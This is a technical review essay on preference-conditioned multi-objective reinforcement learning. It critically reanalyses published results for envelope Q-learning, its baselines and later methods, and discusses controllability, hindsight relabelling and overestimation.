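Yang and colleagues compare the envelope agent with three others. One is multi-objective fitted Q-iteration, with a large linear model in place of the regression trees that Castelletti and colleagues used. Another is a conditioned network that trains on one preference at a time and chooses the next with a procedure called optimistic linear support. That procedure takes too much computation with more than three objectives, so Yang and colleagues ran this method only on Deep Sea Treasure and the dialogue task.

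The most important comparison is with the scalarised baseline, a preference-conditioned network that uses the scalarised update and the same replay techniques as the envelope method. Yang and colleagues describe this baseline as equivalent to the best method of Abels and colleagues, but it outputs a single utility for each action, while that method outputs a vector.

The table gives the means, which Yang and colleagues say come from five training runs per setting. Higher is better for every measure except adaptation error.

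| Test and measure | Fitted Q-iteration | Linear support | Scalarised | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, coverage ratio | 0.639 | 0.751 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Deep Sea Treasure, adaptation error | 139.6 | 34.63 | 0.165 | 0.152 |
| Fruit tree (depth 6), coverage ratio | 0.197 | – | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Fruit tree (depth 6), adaptation error | 0.176 | – | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Dialogue, average utility | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.38 | 2.65 |
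| Super Mario, average utility | – | – | 162.7 | 321.2 |

### A clear lead on the fruit tree and a near tie at sea

The envelope agent has the best mean in every row, but the size and meaning of its lead vary a great deal.

On the fruit tree, every path ends at an optimal fruit, so precision is always 1 and the coverage ratio depends only on recall. A ratio of 0.987 corresponds to about 62 of the 64 fruits, 0.914 to about 54, and 0.197 to about 7. The two neural networks differ less in utility, because an agent that misses a fruit can usually offer a similar one. Users of the scalarised agent lose 1.6% of the utility they could have had, compared with 0.6% for users of the envelope agent.

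On Deep Sea Treasure, the two networks nearly tie. Yang and colleagues explain that ten optimal returns are few enough for the scalarised method to find them all. The other two methods have large adaptation errors, but these are hard to interpret because they are measured relative to the best attainable utility. A user who cares only about time can get at best −1, from a treasure one step away, while a user who cares only about treasure can get a positive utility. At some preference between these two, the best attainable utility is zero, and near that preference even a small loss produces a large relative error.

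The scalarised network also predicted utilities better on this task. Yang and colleagues convert the absolute error (AE) into an adaptation quality, $1/(1+\alpha\cdot\text{AE})$, where 1 is perfect and $\alpha$ is 0.01 for Deep Sea Treasure and 10 for the fruit trees. For predicted utilities, the scalarised network scored 0.950 and the envelope network 0.850. The scalarised network also predicted better in five of seven settings on the depth-5 tree, but the envelope network predicted better in all seven on the depth-7 tree. A maximum over many stored vectors tends to be too high, which might explain the envelope network's poorer predictions on the easy tasks. However, the published figures use absolute errors, so they don't show whether its predictions were too high or too low.

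### What the dialogue figures can support

The envelope assistant completed the booking in 89.5% of dialogues and the scalarised one in 86.4%. Both took 8.08 turns on average, so the envelope assistant was better for nearly any caller.

How much does it help to know the caller's preference? The assistant trained on a fixed reward with a weight of 0.8 on brevity reached an average utility of 2.53 over all callers. That is more than the 2.38 of the scalarised assistant, which could adapt to each caller, and only 0.12 less than the envelope assistant. (The absolute values seem to include some discounting or rescaling. An assistant with a fixed, equally weighted reward, 88.2% success and 8.9 turns should average about 4.4 with the stated rewards, but its published utility is 2.13.)

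The published margins of error on the success rates are ±0.85 points for the envelope assistant and ±0.95 for the scalarised one. These are exactly the 95% confidence intervals for such percentages in 5,000 test dialogues. If the ±0.22 margin on the utilities was calculated the same way, it reflects only chance in which test dialogues were drawn, and the variation between training runs is unknown.

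Yang and colleagues report that the envelope agent beats the scalarised one with $p < 0.05$ on the fruit tree, the dialogue task and Super Mario. Two-sided tests recalculated from the published means and deviations, with five runs each, give p-values of about 0.01 for coverage on the fruit tree, 0.09 for dialogue and 0.07 for Super Mario. The last two fall below 0.05 only with a one-sided test. Treating the dialogue margins as confidence intervals also gives about 0.09. The fruit tree result is therefore the most secure of the three.

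### Super Mario and the agent that ignores its input

The twofold lead on Super Mario is the most striking result in the table. Yang and colleagues also tested both agents under three fixed preferences, and those results change how to interpret that lead.

| Preference | Scalarised | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 162.7 | 321.2 |
| Half progress, half time | 317.1 | 600.9 |
| Half coins, half enemies | 76.7 | 233.3 |
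| Equal weights on all five objectives | 301.7 | 319.7 |

Under equal weights the lead shrinks to 18 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either agent.

An agent could ignore the preferences it is given and always behave as it would for equal weights. Its average utility over uniformly random preferences would then equal its utility under equal weights, because utility is a weighted sum and the random preferences average out to equal weights. For the envelope network, this fixed behaviour would achieve 319.7, practically the same as the 321.2 it achieved by adapting. For the scalarised network, it would achieve 301.7, compared with 162.7 by adapting. On these figures, adapting to the user gained the envelope agent almost nothing on average and nearly halved the scalarised agent's utility.

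The two lopsided preferences lead to a similar conclusion. The envelope agent's utility of 319.7 under equal weights means that its five objectives add up to about 1,598. Deaths can only lower that total, so the other four objectives add up to at least 1,598. The two preferences together put a weight of one half on each of those four. If the agent had kept its equal-weights behaviour for both preferences, its combined utility would have been at least 799. It was 834, so adapting gained the agent at most about 4%. By the same calculation, the scalarised agent would have had a combined utility of at least 754 without adapting, compared with 394 in the experiment.

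Each figure comes from only five runs, and the results vary widely over random preferences, with standard deviations of 147 for the envelope agent and 78 for the scalarised one. The envelope agent's twofold lead is due more to the baseline specialising badly than to its own specialisation. The Super Mario experiment also used the actor-critic version, so it provides little evidence about the Q-learning algorithm.

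### With one sampled preference, the envelope search is off

One variation in the 2019 experiments could isolate the effect of the envelope search. Yang and colleagues trained both agents on the fruit trees for 5,000 episodes per run, varying the number of preferences sampled per learning step, $N_\omega$, from 1 to 128.

| Depth | $N_\omega$ | Coverage, scalarised | Coverage, envelope | Adaptation quality, scalarised | Adaptation quality, envelope |
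|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.924 | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.765 | 0.986 | 0.770 | 0.910 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.914 | 0.987 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
| 6 | 128 | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.871 | 0.954 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.585 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.635 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.697 | 0.654 | 0.511 | 0.685 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.565 | 0.786 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.672 | 0.820 | 0.631 | 0.814 |

With $N_\omega = 1$, the envelope update is the same as the scalarised one, yet at depth 6 the envelope agent finds about 55 fruits and the scalarised agent about 29. The standard deviations in coverage are below 0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Something other than the envelope search must account for it. The output format, and with it the loss, is the obvious candidate, because vector outputs also did better than scalar ones in Abels and colleagues' Minecart tests, where neither network searched other preferences.

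One could still try to estimate the effect of the search from how the gap changes as $N_\omega$ grows. This assumes that the other differences between the agents contribute equally at every $N_\omega$, which nobody has checked. At depth 6, the gap in adaptation quality rises from 0.06 to 0.14 as $N_\omega$ goes from 1 to 4, then settles around 0.08. If we convert adaptation quality back into error, the scalarised agent's error is 1.3 times the envelope agent's at $N_\omega = 1$ and 2.6 to 3.1 times from $N_\omega = 4$ onwards, an increase one would expect if the search helps.

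At depth 7 the pattern reverses. The gap in adaptation quality is widest, at 0.26, when the search is off, and lies between 0.13 and 0.22 in all the other settings. The ratio of the errors is also highest with the search off, at 2.9. If the search were the main source of the advantage, its effect should have been clearer on the harder tree.

The coverage ratio follows a different pattern from adaptation quality at both depths. At depth 6 the coverage gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.07, partly because the envelope agent has almost no room left to improve. At depth 7 it grows unevenly from 0.02 to 0.15, which could mean that a wider search helps the agent retain more fruits when there are many of them. But at $N_\omega = 4$, the default in MORL-Baselines, the scalarised agent covers slightly more, contrary to Yang and colleagues' statement that the envelope agent consistently does better.

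Taken as a whole, the 2019 envelope agent clearly learns more from 5,000 episodes than its baseline does. On trees of depth 6, it does better with 4 preferences per step than the baseline does with 128. It is still unclear how much of this advantage comes from the envelope update, because the experiments lack a control that trains a network with vector outputs and the scalarised update on the same trees.

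### PD-MORL

Basaklar and colleagues compared PD-MORL with envelope Q-learning on the same two navigation tasks. They took most of the envelope agent's coverage ratios from the 2019 paper and measured the agent's hypervolume by running the original code with its default settings.

| Test | Coverage, envelope | Coverage, PD-MORL | Hypervolume, envelope | Hypervolume, PD-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
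| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.994 | 1 | 227.89 | 241.73 |
| Fruit tree, depth 5 | 1 | 1 | 6,920.58 | 6,920.58 |
| Fruit tree, depth 6 | 0.995 | 1 | 8,427.51 | 9,299.15 |
| Fruit tree, depth 7 | 0.819 | 0.92 | 6,395.27 | 11,419.58 |

The largest difference is at depth 7, where PD-MORL has a 79% higher hypervolume. The difference in the number of fruits found is smaller, about 109 of 128 against 89. Hypervolume exaggerates the difference because the reference point is zero on all six nutrients, so the volume that a single fruit covers is the product of its six values. For example, a fruit of length 1 with equal amounts of all six nutrients covers about 18 times as much volume as a fruit of the same length with 0.9 of protein and equal amounts of the other five, although a user who wants protein would much prefer the second. Missing a few balanced fruits can therefore remove a large part of an agent's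 hypervolume.

PD-MORL also had two advantages unrelated to its update rule. On new problems it estimates the expected directions of returns from preliminary training runs, but on these tasks Basaklar and colleagues already knew the optimal returns and used them directly. PD-MORL also collected far more data. It ran ten parallel processes for 100,000 steps each, which by the researchers' description yields a million transitions. An envelope agent with the default 5,000 episodes collects 30,000 at depth 6 and 35,000 at depth 7.

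PD-MORL's ablation on simulated robots suggests that the way of gathering data matters more than the cosine term, which aligns returns with preferences. Removing the parallel exploration reduced hypervolume from 5.41 million to 2.81 million on the walking robot and from 18.8 million to 6.3 million on the one-legged hopper. Removing the cosine term raised hypervolume slightly on the walker, to 5.51 million, and from 7.48 million to 9.12 million on a four-legged robot, though the term helped on two other robots. These tasks differ from the fruit tree, so the ablation can't establish why PD-MORL won there, but extra data is a plausible reason.

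In their comparison, Basaklar and colleagues also repeat a mislabelling from 2019. They list the scalarised baseline's scores under the name of Abels and colleagues' method, and conclude that both newer algorithms are superior to that method. The scores come from a network with scalar outputs, so the original method may perform better than they indicate.

### Choosing preferences instead of sampling them

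Alegre and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between the envelope agent and their own method, GPI-LS. The envelope agent trains on randomly drawn preferences, while GPI-LS trains on the corner weights where generalised policy improvement predicts the largest gain. An extended version, GPI-PD, also learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate more experience. The researchers measured expected utility, averaged over 100 evenly spaced preferences, and maximum utility loss, the largest shortfall from the optimum at any preference. An agent that serves most users well and a few very badly can still have high expected utility, but its maximum utility loss will be large.

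On Deep Sea Treasure, agents could learn for only 4,000 steps per iteration. GPI-LS quickly brought its maximum utility loss close to zero. The envelope agent's results varied widely between runs and were still worse at the end of training. Alegre and colleagues attribute the variation to the random choice of preferences.

Each agent was evaluated in two ways on this task, first following its best known policy for the given preference, then using generalised policy improvement over all the policies it knew. For the envelope agent, the second evaluation combines an envelope search during training with a search across policies during use. The agents ranked the same in both evaluations, so the extra search did not close the gap to GPI-LS.

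On Minecart, Alegre and colleagues used the same network architecture and hyperparameters for all the methods. The envelope agent learned the most slowly over the first ten iterations, but by the end its expected utility was slightly higher than that of a method combining successor features with optimistic linear support. GPI-LS and GPI-PD did better than both throughout. The shared settings make this comparison cleaner than the one with PD-MORL, although settings chosen for GPI-PD may not be the best for an envelope agent.

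GPI-LS wins on Minecart with the scalarised update. This suggests that choosing training preferences carefully and searching across policies when acting can together help more than searching across preferences in the target. The comparison didn't include an envelope agent trained on well-chosen preferences, so it doesn't show that the envelope update is useless. An agent could also combine the envelope update with the methods GPI-LS uses.

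### Tests the method cannot enter

Many newer comparisons use continuous-control tasks, where an agent sets the torque on a robot's joints. Envelope Q-learning handles only discrete actions, so both Basaklar and colleagues and Alegre and colleagues left it out of their robot experiments. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also work mainly on such tasks, training a single preference-conditioned policy for up to nine objectives.

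Ambadkar and colleagues' diagnosis is relevant to the Super Mario agent, which also trains an actor. They found that the learning signals of different objectives opposed each other in 36 to 53% of training steps, and that weighting and adding them before the policy update cancelled 60 to 65% of their combined size. The Mario actor weights its advantages in the same way. Some cancellation is correct, because an action has no net value to a user who gains as much on one objective as they lose on another. Ambadkar and colleagues instead limit each objective's update separately and apply the weights afterwards.

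The standard tests with discrete actions are open to criticism. Jiang and colleagues regard the existing tests for preference-conditioned agents as largely toy tasks, with few actions and with objectives that the rules of the game fix in advance. Their alternative is a simulated city in which an agent allocates resources such as food and labour to competing demands. It has 19 evaluation problems, some with irregular Pareto fronts or five objectives, and three with 100 demands each. The agent's moves are discrete, so an envelope agent could attempt these problems. They would test the method better than another fruit tree task, because the best agents already find nearly all the solutions in the depth 6 version.

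Envelope Q-learning is now more a standard baseline for discrete actions than a leading method. The results of Alegre and colleagues suggest that GPI-LS is a better choice for a new project with discrete actions and few objectives. The choice is less clear with many objectives, because they tested at most three, and the envelope agent's best-supported win was on the fruit tree task, which has six.

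## Whether one network follows the preference it is given

The coverage ratio and hypervolume measure which trade-offs a network can produce, while average utility measures what users receive when they enter their preferences. Users also expect the agent's behaviour to change when they change the weights. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

### Four agents in the three-action problem

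In the three-action problem, action A yields (1, 0), B yields (0, 1) and C yields (0.6, 0.6). Consider five users whose weights $w$ on objective 1 are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and four agents that might serve them:

- The correct agent gives each user the best action, which is B, B, C, A and A.
- The reversed agent gives them A, A, C, B and B.
- The fixed agent always plays C.
- The proportional agent plays A with probability $w$ and B otherwise, so its average return is $(w, 1-w)$.

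| Agent | Coverage ratio | Hypervolume | Utility of best available return | Utility received | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.22 | −0.95 |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | undefined |
| Proportional | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 |

The hypervolume uses (0, 0) as its reference point. For each user, the next column uses the best return the agent produced for any user, while "utility received" uses the return it produced for that user. The rank correlation compares the order of the users' weights on an objective with the order of their returns on it, and is the same for both objectives here.

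The reversed agent can produce every good trade-off but gives most users the wrong one. They receive about a quarter of the attainable utility and would be better off with the fixed agent, which ignores their preferences. With the proportional agent, every increase in a weight raises the return on that objective. Its correlation is even higher than that of the correct agent, which treats some neighbouring users alike. But it never plays C, so users in the middle receive less utility than they could. Utility received is the only measure that ranks the correct agent alone at the top. However, judging a utility of 0.75 requires knowing that 0.82 was possible, and in a large problem nobody knows the best possible figure.

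### Measuring controllability

In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) define controllability as the degree to which changes in preference yield the desired changes in behaviour. Let $v_\omega$ be the vector return an agent achieves when it acts for $\omega$, and let $f^d$ score how well that return suits the preference on objective $d$. The controllability of objective $d$ is

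$$\text{CO}^d = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[f^d(\omega, v_\omega)\big],$$

and adding up the objectives gives an overall figure. The definition leaves $f^d$ open. For weighted sums, they recommend Spearman's rank correlation, which is the one in the table above. It runs from −1 to 1, and they report it separately for each objective because an agent may respond well to one weight and not at all to another.

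Their experiment tests whether the usual scores can distinguish an agent that receives the preference (the conditioned agent) from agents that don't. All the agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, and play Tetris, a version of Snake with many snakes, or a battle game between two teams of five. For each method and game, they trained 30 agents, selected the best runs, and tested the conditioned agent on 30 evenly spaced preferences. The table compares the conditioned agent with an ordinary PPO agent trained on one fixed reward.

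| Game | Hypervolume, fixed / conditioned | Expected utility, fixed / conditioned | Rank correlations, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | 1.33 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.69 | deaths 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 / 1.02 | 1.99 / 1.97 | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, deaths 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 / 0.43 | 5.68 / 5.82 | combos 0.87, drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |

Hypervolume and expected utility are both higher for the uncontrollable agent in two of the three games. The cosine similarity between weights and returns, which some earlier papers used, is 0.783 for both agents on Snake, so it does not distinguish them there.

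"Expected utility" here means the utility of the best available return, so the reversed agent would get the highest possible score. Other papers use the same term for the utility the agent receives, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

The battle game result reflects more than a blind spot in the scores. The formula can only overrate an agent that gives users the wrong returns, yet the conditioned agent still scores well below the agent that ignores preferences. The agent that ignores preferences therefore serves the average user of that game better. Controllability is useful only if the available behaviours are good enough, which is why de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose it as a complement to the existing scores.

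The correlation of −0.66 means the snake tends to eat fewer corpses of other snakes when the user gives corpses more weight. The researchers suspect that the reward design is the cause. The reward is 0.01 for eating a corpse and −1 for dying, so even with a weight of 0.9 on corpses and 0.1 on deaths, one death outweighs eleven corpses.

With three or more objectives, a low correlation does not always indicate a fault. Suppose that the only attainable returns are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first is best under the preference (0.3, 0.7, 0), and the second is best under (0.4, 0, 0.6). The weight on objective 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but an optimal agent's return on it drops from 1 to 0 because the other two weights also change.

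In a 2019 test of responsiveness, Yang and colleagues plotted the dialogue assistant's success rate against the caller's weight on success, averaging about 500 dialogues for each point. Success rose with the weight for both the envelope and the scalarised assistant, and stayed flat for the assistants with fixed rewards. The envelope assistant did best wherever the weight on success was above 0.5. This is good evidence that the network responds in the right direction on a task with two objectives, but weak evidence that it does so on harder tasks. On Super Mario, the envelope agent gained almost nothing on average by adapting.

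### Where in the computation to combine the objectives

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test responsiveness on simulated humanoid robots in *One Policy, Many Styles*. Each robot earns a fixed task reward for walking at a given speed in a given direction. A preference weights five aspects of its walking style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness.

PPO can apply these weights at several points. At the reward level, it adds up the weighted rewards as they arrive, and a single critic learns to predict the total. At the advantage level, a separate critic for each objective estimates how much better an action was than expected, and PPO adds up the weighted estimates. At the loss level, PPO limits the size of each objective's update separately, then applies the weights. A fourth variant, PCGrad, also removes the conflicting parts of the objectives' gradients. Its results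 were close to those of the loss-level variant.

Huang and colleagues measure the response by raising one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 while keeping the others in proportion to one another. This avoids the problem in the example with three objectives. If the preference weights all the rewards, an optimal agent's return on the objective whose weight is raised cannot fall, though the fixed task reward weakens this guarantee. "Own response" is the average slope of that objective's return, and "leakage" is the average size of the slopes of the other four. The figures are means over three training runs.

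| Software and level | Own response | Leakage | Ratio | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.414 |
| MimicKit, reward | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit, advantage | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit, loss | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.858 |

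Huang and colleagues conclude that combining the objectives early gives a wider range of behaviour, while combining them late gives more precise control. The lower leakage appears in both software frameworks, but the wider range appears only in ProtoMotions, where reward-level training had about three times the hypervolume of the others. In MimicKit, it had the lowest hypervolume.

I would put less weight on the ProtoMotions half of the table.

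There, the policies that combine the objectives late earn only about half as much task reward, so they may have trained less well. A policy that barely responds to its weights will also show little leakage. Under advantage-level training, the robot moved more smoothly in 53% of comparisons when the weight on smoothness rose, hardly better than chance. In MimicKit, where all the methods walk about equally well, the differences are small.

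Leakage is not always a fault. In the three-action problem, the correct agent moves from B to A as $w$ rises from 0 to 1. It gains 1 on objective 1 (the response) and loses 1 on objective 2 (the leakage), so its ratio of response to leakage is 1. An agent could get a higher ratio by not making trade-offs that its user wants.

The study uses PPO throughout and does not test the envelope update. Envelope Q-learning also keeps a separate value for each objective until it compares candidates, but we can't infer from this similarity how much its behaviour leaks.

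### Relabelling with the trade-off achieved

A network can follow only the preferences its training has prepared it for. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) shows how hindsight relabeling, a popular way of reusing data, can narrow the range of those preferences.

The original hindsight experience replay treats the place a robot reached as its goal, so a failed attempt becomes a valid example of success. The same method applied to preferences replaces the preference the agent was given with the rewards it obtained, rescaled to sum to one. For example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 become the preference (0.75, 0.25).

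The analogy is weak, because an agent can't reach a preference the way a robot reaches a place. Suppose a hopping robot has to balance speed against energy and falls over after a short shuffle. The shuffle has some ratio of speed to energy, but it isn't good behaviour for a user who weights the two in that ratio. If the robot keeps falling, training uses the same narrow group of preferences again and again.

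Bonin and colleagues tested this relabelling with four algorithms on nine continuous-control tasks, mostly simulated robots. They normally used 16 training runs per setting and measured the utility received. Relabelling lowered utility by up to four standard deviations in 19 of the 36 settings, raised it in one, and had no clear effect in the other 16.

Part of the harm reported for such relabelling comes from a bug-like detail in the standard formula, which sets negative rewards to zero before rescaling. An objective whose rewards are always negative, such as energy use, then never receives any weight. Correcting this removed the harm completely on two-objective Ant, a four-legged robot task. The 19 harmful cases all remained after the correction.

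Relabelling changes which preferences the network trains on. It doesn't make a transition false, and in 34 of 36 settings the network's prediction errors were smaller on relabelled transitions than on the originals, so bad data does not explain the collapses. On the two-objective hopper, one of the algorithms lost nothing when half of the transitions were relabelled at random, about half a standard deviation when three quarters were, and 3.5 standard deviations when all of them were. Keeping the requested preferences on a modest share of transitions was enough to prevent the collapse.

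To describe the harm, Bonin and colleagues introduce abandoned preference mass, the share of preferences for which utility falls below 90% of what the agent achieves without relabelling. It averaged 69% in the harmed settings. They also count the effective number of trade-offs the agent offers, which is highest when each one serves an equal share of preferences. For the correct agent in the three-action problem, where A and B each serve 40% of preferences and C serves 20%, this number is 2.9. It tracked the harm much less closely than abandoned preference mass did, because an agent can keep a varied set of returns while all of them get worse. The researchers acknowledge that abandoned preference mass tracks the harm more closely partly because they compute it from the same returns as the utility. Both statistics describe the set of returns an agent can produce, so neither would detect the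 reversed agent.

Their remedy is to move the requested preference only a quarter of the way towards the achieved one:

$$\omega_{\text{used}} = 0.75\,\omega_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\,\omega_{\text{achieved}}.$$

If a user asks for (0.9, 0.1) and the robot achieves (0.2, 0.8), training uses (0.725, 0.275). Even if the robot achieves the same trade-off every time, the training preferences still span three quarters of the original range of weights. Training on these blended preferences restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed settings and cut the abandoned mass to 6%. It also increased the benefit in the one setting where relabelling had helped, but harmed one of the 16 neutral settings.

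*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, reports that relabelling transitions with the achieved trade-off helped one of the four algorithms that Bonin and colleagues tested. The two results may be compatible if enough transitions keep their requested preference, but that is a guess.

Envelope Q-learning and the method of Basaklar and colleagues instead relabel with random preferences, regardless of what the agent achieved, so a run of similar failures cannot narrow the range of preferences. The closest test in the 2026 study was a variant with uniformly random relabelling, run with one algorithm on two tasks. The effects were −0.15 and +0.12 standard deviations. Neither was distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out a moderate effect. The study did not test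 envelope Q-learning or any task with discrete actions.

### Training on the preferences served worst

Random sampling avoids the collapse, but the network may still get too little training on difficult preferences. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) examine this for language models in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. Their method, MAESTRO, states the preference in words in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO on the weighted sum of the reward models' scores.

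When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model lists some if all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about local laws and licences if the weights are equal, and declines to answer if all the weight is on harmlessness.

Lee and colleagues first tried fixed ways of sampling preferences. Concentrating them near equal weights was the best of three choices when harmlessness competed with helpfulness, but the worst when humour competed with helpfulness. A designer can't know in advance which choice will work, so MAESTRO adjusts the sampling during training. In each round it samples eight preferences, measures the current model's utility for each, and shifts the sampling distribution towards those with low utility. The model then trains on preferences from the new distribution. Formally, the model maximises its expected utility while an adversary picks the distribution that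 minimises it.

| Objectives | Lowest utility at any preference, MAESTRO | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | 0.760 | 0.407 |
| Humorous and helpful | 1.084 | 0.665 |
| Good and faithful summaries | −0.282 | −0.184 |

MAESTRO's lowest utility across preferences is higher than that of the other methods on both assistant tasks, but not on summarisation, where its average utility is third best. Lee and colleagues attribute the summarisation result to the two summary scores being nearly independent, which leaves little to trade off. Training MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models.

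The other methods in these comparisons also train or combine their models differently, so the adversary is not the only difference. Comparing the adversary with the three fixed distributions isolates its effect. In that test, it had a modest advantage for harmlessness and helpfulness, and a substantial one for humour and helpfulness.

Low utility is also an imperfect sign that a preference needs more training. In the three-action problem, the correct agent achieves a utility of 0.6 at equal weights and 1 at either extreme. An adversary that selects preferences with low utility would move training towards equal weights, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The GPI-LS method of Alegre and colleagues avoids this by choosing preferences according to predicted improvement.

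MAESTRO doesn't include an envelope update, so its results are not evidence for or against one. Envelope Q-learning uses the same sampled preferences for training and for its search, so if the two were combined, concentrating those preferences in one region would also narrow the set of vectors that the search can find.

### When an average hides what happened

Even with well-chosen preferences, a network that stores average returns can mislead the agent. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call one such problem value-function interference, which arises when utility is not a weighted sum.

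In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, utility is twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. One action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and either outcome has a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. A second action always yields (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 16 − 9 = 7, so the first action is always better. But the agent stores the first action's average return, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, and so it picks the second action. Vamplew and colleagues trained a table-based agent on this choice 100 times for each combination of settings. With learning rates up to 0.7, all but one of the runs ended with the agent choosing the wrong action.

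Interference can occur even without randomness in the environment. If two later actions are equally good and the agent picks between them at random, the value it stores for the earlier state is again a misleading average. Breaking ties consistently lowered the share of runs that produced a wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points. Some wrong policies remained because the preferred action also changes while the agent is learning.

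Weighted sums avoid this problem, because the average of two vectors with equal utility has that same utility. The envelope update can also consider the averaged vector for other preferences, but the average never has higher utility than the best attainable return, because an agent can attain it by choosing at random between the two options. For example, (9, 2) and (2, 9) tie at equal weights, and their average is (5.5, 5.5). For the preference (0.8, 0.2), the average is worth 5.5 and the correct entry, (9, 2), is worth 7.6, so the search would not select the average.

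### Overestimated values

Vamplew and colleagues also tested how overestimated values affect an agent's choices. They used a ten-option bandit, which is a problem with a single decision. Each option stood for one route in a version of Deep Sea Treasure and had that route's true return in treasure and time. The test involved no learning. For each of 1,000 decisions, they drew random parameters for the utility function, added positive errors to the true returns, and checked whether the option that then looked best was actually the best. They repeated this for errors of different sizes, up to 5.

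When every option had the same error on both objectives, a weighted sum made no mistakes. The weights add up to one, so an error of 2 raises every utility by 2 and leaves the order unchanged. A utility function with a threshold did far worse, and with large errors almost all its choices were wrong. For example, a user might want the most treasure from a trip of at most 13 steps. A route that takes 14 steps exceeds the limit, but an error of 2.5 makes it look like 11.5 steps. In one such case, the route rose from eighth place to first. A third function, based on the distance from an ideal point, performed better than the threshold function but worse than the weighted sum.

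When the errors differed between options, the weighted sum also made mistakes, but it was still considerably more reliable than the threshold. Envelope Q-learning uses weighted sums, so it could make such mistakes if its search produces uneven errors.

### Does a search over preferences make overestimation worse?

On statistical grounds, the envelope search should overestimate values more, because it takes its maximum over more noisy estimates. With independent errors, the average excess rose from 0.56 for two candidates to 2.51 for 100, but one network's errors for similar preferences are similar. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the figures fall to 0.18 and 0.79. If the errors were identical for all preferences, searching over preferences would add no excess. The excess should also vary between states and be largest where many candidates are nearly tied.

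How much this matters for learning is less clear. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) reports single-objective experiments in which overestimation sometimes helped. Overestimation leads an agent to explore actions that look better than they are, which is useful if the uncertain region is valuable and wasteful if it is not. The extra overestimation from the envelope search could have either effect.

Double Q-learning offers some protection. In the update as Demirel and colleagues write it, this protection covers both the search over preferences and the choice of action.

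The evidence for the envelope update is indirect. On the fruit trees, the agent served users better when the search covered 128 preferences than when it covered one, so any added overestimation did not outweigh the benefits. But covering more preferences also meant more training pairs per step, which could explain some of the improvement. The fruit trees are also a milder test than longer tasks with random outcomes would be. Episodes last only six or seven steps, and the target for the last step is the fruit's exact value, which limits how far errors can build up.

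A direct test would hold the number of training pairs constant, vary only how many preferences the search covers, and record whether predicted utilities are above or below those the agent achieves. Yang and colleagues published only the absolute size of such errors, and the bandit experiment involved no search over preferences. It is reasonable to infer that the wider maximum increases overestimation, but these experiments did not measure it.

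## Preferences that are given, change or stay hidden

In the experiments so far, the test program gave the agent its preference weights. In practice, the weights have to come from someone, who may change them from day to day or never state them.

### Weights the user can state

When the preference is known, the network takes it as an input and needs no further training. When Yang and colleagues compared dialogue assistants, the envelope assistant had the highest utility at almost every weight the caller placed on success. On adaptation quality, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814, the best fixed assistant 0.728 and the scalarised one 0.614.

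It is harder to get the weights from the caller, who is unlikely to know what a weight of 0.7 on success means. An exchange rate is easier to ask for. Suppose a caller finds one more question only just worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by $\Delta$. Since the two weights sum to one, the earlier threshold for asking a question then gives

$$\omega_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{1+20\Delta}.$$

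A caller who would answer a question to raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points has a weight of 0.71 on success, and one who would answer only for a rise of 10 points has a weight of 0.33. These weights depend on the reward of 20 for a success, which the designers chose. With a reward of 40, the second caller's weight would be 0.2, although the caller's wishes are the same. Weights can't be carried over from one system to another unless both use the same reward scales.

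A caller may also change their mind halfway through. Because utility is a sum, the rewards already collected don't affect which action is best from then on, so the assistant can use the new weights from the next turn.

### Learning while the weights change

Abels and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the agent has no separate learning phase and must learn while the weights change. They count regret from the first step, so practising for preferences that have not come up yet increases regret. In the sparse version of their Minecart test, the agent gets new random weights every 50,000 steps. In the regular version, the weights move gradually to a new random target over ten episodes.

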